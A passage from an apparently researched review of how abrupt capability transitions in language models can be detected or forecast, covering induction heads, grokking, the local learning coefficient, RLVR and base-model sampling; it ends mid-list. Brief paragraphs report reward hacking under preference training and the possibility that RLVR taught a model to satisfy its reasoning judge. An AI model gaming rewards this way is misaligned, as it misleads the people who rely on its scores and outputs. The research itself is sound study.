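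One-layer models showed none of these changes, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let each head blend the vector it matches against at one token with the vector from the token before. This allowed a single layer to do what normally takes two. With the alteration, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

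The evidence for large models is weaker and mostly correlational. With only 15 checkpoints per model, two changes can easily seem to coincide. They may also share a cause. Perhaps the model first starts combining the outputs of different layers at this point, which would make induction heads and much else possible.

An abrupt change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became induction-like, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole model. Other abrupt changes go unnoticed, because most transitions are too small to show in the total loss. Researchers who track the loss on each example and group examples with similar histories find concepts that a model learned abruptly while the total loss curve stayed smooth. These measurements are continuous, so the objection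 that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps does not apply.

### Grokking and progress measures

Olsson and colleagues detected the induction-head transition by locating its window in complete runs. Researchers have come closer to tracking a transition by studying grokking in a much smaller setting. A network groks when it gets its training examples right early on, does badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then abruptly gets those right too.

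In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, but generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

They then worked out how the trained network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds by rotating. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer of weights represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. Later parts of the network combine these with a school identity,

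$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

and its counterpart for the sine, where $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of approximately

$$\sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. All five waves peak together when $c$ is the correct sum, and they partly cancel elsewhere. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies did serious damage, whereas deleting everything else from the output cut the loss by 70%.

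After identifying the circuit, Nanda and colleagues used two quantities, restricted loss and excluded loss, to measure how much of it was present in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circuit begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises when the network starts to depend on the circuit even for sums it had memorised.

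| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit formed over 8,000 epochs while the test score barely moved. The score jumped only when the memorised answers disappeared. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, and the circuit can do the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs.

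Nobody could have used these thousands of epochs of apparent warning during the run, because both measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. At epoch 2,000, an observer would have had 56 possible frequencies to choose from and no reason yet to suspect that the network would add by rotation. Even if the observer had known the right frequencies, the curves would have shown no threshold at which the jump must follow. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

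Other researchers have looked for signals that do not depend on knowing the circuit. A popular one is the overall size of the weights, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that it typically shifts at or after the transition, too late for a warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites an earlier, more promising result from modular arithmetic, where the curvature of the loss in directions at right angles to the training path rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised.

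Signals like these can fail on new runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, assembled 466 grokking runs, including some in which the network never generalised. One probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance, it raised alarms on runs where no transition followed, and it responded mainly to the experimenter's interventions. An alarm based on the size of the weights worked on ordinary runs but gave no warning when Howe held that size fixed.

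Grokking experiments also differ greatly from pretraining. The network passes over a tiny dataset thousands of times, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings apply to large language models.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, have a measure they can compute without knowing any of a model's circuits. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a language model of about 3 million weights.

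Suppose training has reached weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $\ell$. Consider all the nearby weights, in a ball $B$, whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks too:

$$V(\epsilon) = \int_B \mathbb{1}\{\ell(w) \le \ell(w^*) + \epsilon\}\,dw \;\sim\; c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $c$ and $m are other constants of the landscape. Suppose a model has two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much, so the model is effectively simpler.

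Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by wandering through nearby weights with a noisy version of gradient descent:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, the average is over the weights visited, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The estimate is small if most nearby weights have nearly as low a loss as $w^*$.

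They plotted the estimate across training and treated its plateaus as boundaries, which divided the run into five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. They had thus identified the induction transition from the geometry of the loss. Runs that started from other random weights divided similarly.

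*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that researchers did not determine the main changes in the fifth stage, which shows how hard it is to interpret a stage without starting from a known mechanism. The coefficient can show that something is changing, but Hoogland and colleagues used separate measurements to identify the changes in the first four stages, and several of those measurements were designed for structures known from earlier work. The theory also defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one.

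This method still detects transitions only after they happen. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before locating its plateaus, and a plateau marks the end of a stage only if the curve later moves again. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

### Forecasting when induction heads will form

The first successful forecasts of timing did not require looking inside the model being forecast. Induction heads had turned out not to always form in the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) found that they formed at around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models trained for the study, and at around 2 billion in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. The timing changed with the batch size, the number of text sequences the model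 processes per weight update.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turned this into a formula. If $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size, meaning the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences it is about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Larger batches bring the transition forward in updates and push it back in tokens, which explains why the earlier window did not hold.

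Model size made no significant difference. The formula fits 35 models ranging from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986. In a stricter test, the formula was fitted to 28 of the models and explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the other seven, across five different splits.

Even with a high correlation over several orders of magnitude, the formula can have a sizeable error in a single case. For Pythia, it puts the transition at about 0.8 billion tokens. In the public checkpoints, Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and a nearly complete induction head at 2.1 billion, so the transition took at least a quarter more tokens than the formula implies.

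Aoyama and colleagues also found that whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. They trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how reliably a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the next token was the same only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

A developer knows $B$ and $C$ before the run begins, so this is real forecasting. Interpretability contributed the definition of an induction head and the test for one, but the forecast is based on an empirical regularity across dozens of runs that had already gone through the same transition. It gives the same date for every run with the same settings.

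Howe used each run's internal activity to try to forecast when that run would acquire induction. The study trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting weights, and they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe tracked a precursor, the previous-token head, which is the first half of the induction circuit, and raised an alarm when its score passed 0.10. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the transitions (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the steps leading up to the transition. An alarm based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the transition had in effect begun.

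To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had one layer. The warning did not trigger for any of them. Howe then fixed the rule, published it, and applied it once to new runs. The transition fell inside the predicted 300-step interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

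Howe also tried to break the rule, and succeeded twice. The first time, Howe used a language in which the previous token is useful in its own right. Models that could not acquire induction still developed previous-token heads, and all 10 set off the alarm. Requiring an early behavioural sign of copying at the same moment removed these false alarms. The second time, Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The gap between alarm and transition more than doubled, so a forecast based on a fixed interval of 975 steps would have been too early.

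Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the transition, about 84%. Howe's final rule therefore places the transition between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all 5 new runs with a different learning rate. But the range it gives is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans nearly 1,400 steps, not much narrower than the whole spread among the original 30 models.

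Checkpoints from ordinary language models support the view that previous-token heads form before induction becomes strong. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open models, these heads were present at a checkpoint where induction was still weak or absent. These public collections include only one run for each set of settings, so they cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs.

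Howe's work is the clearest case in language models of using internal activity to make a forecast in advance and then scoring it, though it covers only one ability in small models. Its precursor is half of a mechanism that researchers had already analyzed. No one has identified the corresponding half for most abilities that developers would like warning of. A company that trains a leading model only once doesn't have 30 similar runs from which to learn the usual delay between precursor and ability, or failed runs with which to count false alarms. Researchers separately start RLVR from successive pretraining checkpoints to study whether something inside a checkpoint predicts the result.

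### Abrupt transitions inside reinforcement learning

A capability jump from a new training method can include abrupt transitions within a single run. For example, RLVR is a new training method relative to pretraining, and an RLVR run may have abrupt transitions of its own.

The clearest example is in *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They took Manufactoria, an online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and turned it into a programming language that no model could have seen before. A typical task is to write a program that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colours. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems.

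Ordinary RLVR made no progress because the model's attempts all failed, which gave it nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from a checkpoint of the partial-credit run. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly and ended near 100%.

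Simple arithmetic explains much of this shape. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, for a total of 768. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program turns up about once in 13 steps, and the model learns nothing from the other steps. At a success rate of 5%, at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds on more than half of the problems. Learning speeds up as success becomes more common, so an unchanging process can produce a long plateau and then a steep rise.

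*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model that trains on problems of several lengths. Under the paper's assumptions, each time the model moves to longer problems, it gets almost no reward for a long stretch, and then reward rises rapidly. During that stretch, training on the shorter problems keeps sharpening internal features that the longer ones also need, even after reward on the shorter problems has stopped rising. If real models behave the same way, a measure of those features would be the counterpart of restricted loss, and researchers would have the same difficulty knowing beforehand which features to measure.

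There are several reasons to be cautious about the Manufactoria result. The reward counts only programs that pass every test, and such a score can make steady improvement look sudden. Plotting the share of tests passed over the same 450 steps would help show whether that happened here. The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate could still have been about one in 4,000. It had also already been through post-training. The partial-credit stage supplied information that the final reward did not, so the result depends on a designer who knew how to grade an incomplete program.

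R1-Zero's "aha moment", the sudden rise in its use of "wait" while rechecking its work, is weaker evidence of a transition because a word count measures style. Evidence of a new ability would have to show that the rechecking corrected errors and that these corrections raised accuracy at the same point. A comparison with how often the base model already wrote such passages is also needed, because web text contains many examples of people changing their minds, and reinforcement learning might only have made an existing behavior more frequent.

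Researchers have barely begun to forecast transitions during reinforcement learning. Barez and colleagues describe one study of models being trained on human preferences, where the risk is reward hacking: the model learns to score well while people find its answers worse. A predictor built on signs such as falling variety in the outputs distinguished cases heading for reward hacking from the others with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those signs come mostly from the model's outputs and the reward system rather than from its internal mechanisms.

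Nested transitions also make short trials of a new method unreliable. A developer who had stopped the Manufactoria run 400 steps after it switched back to the all-or-nothing reward would have seen a success rate below 1% and could reasonably have concluded that the method did not work.

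## What sampling from base models shows

The capability records don't show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes rare ones common. Researchers can investigate this by having a base model try the same problem hundreds or thousands of times and checking whether any attempt succeeds. The test needs only the model's outputs, so researchers could have run it before the first reasoning models came out.

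### Counting rare successes

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.1%, so an ordinary test with one attempt would almost certainly record a failure. Its pass@100 is about 10%, and its pass@1,000 is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

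Researchers cannot observe $p$ directly. They draw $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts, picked from the $n$, that contain no correct one. With one correct attempt out of ten and $k = 5$, half of the groups contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the first formula would give 0.41, and this shortcut tends to underestimate.

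A high pass@k means that at least one of k sampled attempts is likely to be correct. But a user benefits only if something can identify the correct attempt, as RLVR's automatic check does during training.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared base models from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with RLVR versions that other groups had trained from them. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics with pictures,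 but the starting models there had already had some post-training.

With one attempt ($k = 1$), the RLVR models scored higher. The base models' scores rose faster as $k$ grew, and overtook the RLVR models' scores somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set:

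| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model's success rate on a single attempt had nearly tripled, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts had fallen by about 5 percentage points. But on MATH500, an easier set in the same study, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly above the base model's 96.2% at $k = 256$. Longer training with one of those algorithms later brought its score below the base model's.

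Two models can have similar pass@k scores but solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 consecutive programming problems, an RLVR model solved 20, and the model it was trained from had solved 19 of those.

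Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's solutions. The base model's perplexity on 16 of these solutions to each of two AIME problems was about as low as on the most typical of its own solutions. They conclude that RLVR models' reasoning paths already lie within the base model's distribution.

The perplexity test only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. It covers only two problems, and perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a few unlikely choices in a long text barely change it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens that the base model would each choose only one time in ten. Its perplexity is about 2% higher than if those ten tokens had been certain, but the base model is ten billion times less likely to write it. The pass@k comparison is better evidence because it counts solutions that the base model did write.

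Pass@k can also show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and it scored well above its base model at every $k$ they tried.

### Lucky guesses and unsound reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also score by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score about 64% at $k = 1{,}024$. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a set of probability questions has only 30 different answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with no RLVR on these tasks got a perfect score at $k = 8{,}192$.

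Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They tested models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. Before RLVR, the Qwen model solved 14.9% of them in at least one attempt in five; after standard RLVR, it solved 22.7%. At a threshold of four in five, the scores were 1.1% and 12.0%. Yue and colleagues would not dispute that RLVR makes success more reliable, but the base model's lead at large $k$ may come partly from successes too rare to count as ability.

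Yue and colleagues anticipated that some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Their programming results follow the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, at least one solution was sound. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case.

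Judging whether a solution is sound can be difficult. Yue and colleagues present one base model's solution as a correct chain of thought, but it contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, starts again twice and reaches the right answer, 73. In the final calculation, it adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it should have 905.

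*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another language model judges the chain of thought correct. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. The base model again caught up when only answers were scored, but when the reasoning was scored too, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier sets and none on Minerva.

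This result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand but could not check them all. They acknowledge that RLVR may instead have taught the model to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

The two groups got different results on programming, which needs no such judge. Yue and colleagues reported the usual pattern for RLVR models that included DeepCoder-14B. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions of the same programming benchmark, even at large $k$. Other researchers had trained both models from R1-distilled Qwen models using RLVR, but with different recipes. Both findings can be right if RLVR's effect on coverage depends on the recipe.

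### How training loses solutions and gains them

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model already solves some of the time. A typical run samples each problem eight times. If the model succeeds with probability 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so more training on it cannot raise the score. But that training keeps concentrating the model on solutions it already favours, and the model can stop finding rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's run on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

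They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the gains did not show in the total score. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their algorithm could learn from these failures because, unlike R1-Zero's, it penalises every wrong attempt even when none is right.

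Luck may account for some of these gains. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and a fresh batch of 256 attempts would then have a 40% chance of including a success without any training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved and the trained model no longer does, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses.

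A model can learn to solve a new problem without learning any new steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem about one time in eight. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this compounding of errors across steps the multiplicative barrier, and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving abilities the model already has. In this example, people who say RLVR only brings out what was there and people who say it adds something new would both have a point, because the base model could already do every step, but no realistic amount of sampling would have found the whole solution.

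Longer training may also help. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found new reasoning patterns after prolonged reinforcement learning, along with some loss of pass@k. *ProRL* suggested that earlier runs had often covered only one domain, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin.

Models gain more when they also learn from a stronger model's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models. Standard RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In a second version, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what each model could solve, and the models learned from these before the reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this cycle raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models.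 The stronger model's solutions, much like the partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment, supplied information that the reward did not contain, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to the task. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that already works, but it may produce new behaviour at the edge of the model's competence.

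### Reasoning without retraining

Nearly all of this work came after o1. An important exception is Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, which appeared in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Wang and Zhou, of Google DeepMind, used models that already existed, including Google's PaLM 2, and changed only how the computer picked tokens:

1. They gave the model a question in a plain question-and-answer format, with no request to reason.
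2. They took the ten most likely first tokens and began one answer with each.
3. They continued each answer by always picking the most likely next token.
4. They kept the answer in which the model was most confident, measured by how far the probability of each token in the final answer exceeded that of the runner-up.

One problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 but every second one costs 60% of that. When PaLM 2 started its answer with the most likely token, it incorrectly gave $60. When it started with the tenth most likely, "We", it worked through the discount and reached the correct total of $64. Its confidence was 0.03 for the first answer and 0.99 for the second.

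On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the largest PaLM 2 model's score from 34.8% to 63.2%. The version Google fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 67.8%. A majority vote over ten ordinary random samples scored only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began by stating an answer.

Researchers already knew that written reasoning helps, and the same model scored 75.1% when prompted to reason. Wang and Zhou showed that the model could also produce such reasoning without that prompt. They found that correct chains of reasoning were common when a problem took one or two steps but hard to find when it took three or more. On a coin-tracking task, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four.

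A reader of this paper in early 2024 could have learned that pretrained models could do more than ordinary use showed. The results gave no sign that models would produce reasoning chains thousands of tokens long with repeated self-correction, or of which training method would lead to them.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, later used more elaborate sampling to try to match RLVR. If a base model writes a complete answer with probability $p$, their method aims to produce it with probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number such as 4. This favours answers that are likely as a whole. Suppose one answer, with probability 0.4, begins with "A", and two others, with probability 0.3 each, begin with "B". Picking the likelier first word gives "B", which has a total probability of 0.6. Raising each whole answer's probability to the fourth power gives 0.0256 for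 the "A" answer and 0.0162 for the two "B" answers together, so the method favours the "A" answer.

One sampling method repeatedly rewrites a base model's answer from a random point and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Without any additional training, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark. It did better than reinforcement learning on a programming benchmark outside the domain of the reinforcement learning training.

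Power sampling from a base model no longer matches RLVR on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always picking the most likely token and left more answers without a result. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that power sampling beats simpler sampling only when the base model already suits the task.

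Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model alongside its RLVR version. They used the RLVR model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which was 90% of the full gain from RLVR. Each substituted token also affected the text that followed, and the average answer became almost twice as long. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model alone, so raising accuracy need not reduce variety as much as standard RLVR does.

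The RLVR model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35% of the gain from RLVR. Most of the rest came from choices later in the response, which Zhang and colleagues could locate only because they had the finished RLVR model. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of those choices.

### Habits that separated two base models

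Base models also differ in how much they gain from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically for 250 steps on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

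Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before the training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and even more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Qwen and Llama also differ in ways other than these habits, so Gandhi and colleagues added the habits to Llama and repeated the training. They did this by fine-tuning Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen, even when every solution in the set was wrong. When the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholders, Llama scored 30% to 35%. In another experiment, Llama also matched Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text rich in the habits,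 while similar text without them helped little. These experiments are good evidence that the habits caused the difference, but they cover only one game and models of 3 billion weights.

During reinforcement learning, the Llama model that had learned all four habits checked its work and backtracked more often, but set subgoals and worked backwards less often. Each of the last two habits persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

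### What a forecaster could have learned from samples

If sampling produces a correct solution that isn't a lucky guess, the model can reach that solution. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because even after 1,000 failed attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Training also draws far more samples than any such test. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, or over four million by step 8,200, and it improved along the way.

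Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the base model sets a ceiling, the ceiling is too high for a precise forecast. Before RLVR, their Qwen model scored 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. A forecaster could have predicted that RLVR would raise the single-attempt score to somewhere between those figures. It rose to 28.3%. To narrow that range, researchers can run training experiments to test whether pass@k predicts the gain, or compare the models' internals as well as their outputs.

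Sampling also cannot identify which rare behaviours a later method will amplify. A base model occasionally backtracks, switches languages, opens with "Alright" or does any number of other things, and pass@k does not distinguish among them. Gandhi and colleagues chose their four habits after o1 and R1 had made long, self-correcting reasoning familiar. Someone sampling from GPT-4 in 2023 could have found the same habits, but would have needed another reason to count them.

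## What comparing model internals before and after shows

Sampling from a base model shows what it can write, but not how it does so. Researchers who have both a base model and the reasoning model trained from it can compare their internals. They can find the activity that accompanies a habit such as backtracking in one model, check whether the other model has it too, and test what it does there. These comparisons are the most direct evidence from interpretability on what the new training methods changed. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model already had, at least for mathematics in models of up to 32 billion weights. But all of them start from an existing reasoning model or from running the new training, so they do not show that anyone could have found the same things beforehand.

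### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, 1,536 of them in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which a researcher adds during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The weights stay as they were.

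The simplest way to obtain a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this for models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. GPT-4o labelled each sentence in the models' reasoning by its function, such as expressing doubt or abandoning an approach. The researchers averaged the models' activity around sentences of one kind and subtracted the average over all the text. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

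That method requires someone to decide which behaviour to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activity from a few components at a time, finds recurring patterns without such a list. For activity $x$, one common design computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then name a component after reading the passages on which it is most active. The name describes when the component is active, which is a poor guide to how it affects the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) report that components with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output, and that few of them push it in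 one consistent direction.

### A base model that writes and a reasoning model that steers

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, combined the two tools. For each pair of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it, they worked in three stages:

1. They ran the reasoning model on 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, averaged its activity over each sentence it wrote, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. They deliberately allowed very few components, between 5 and 15 in the versions they chose, so that each would capture a broad kind of reasoning step. Another language model named the categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declaration".
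2. They fed the reasoning model's answers to the base model and marked every position where the base model's most likely next token differed from the one in the text. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, set the strength.
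3. They built a hybrid to solve new problems. Both models read the text so far. If they favour the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they differ, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activity, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activity, and the base model chooses the token.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

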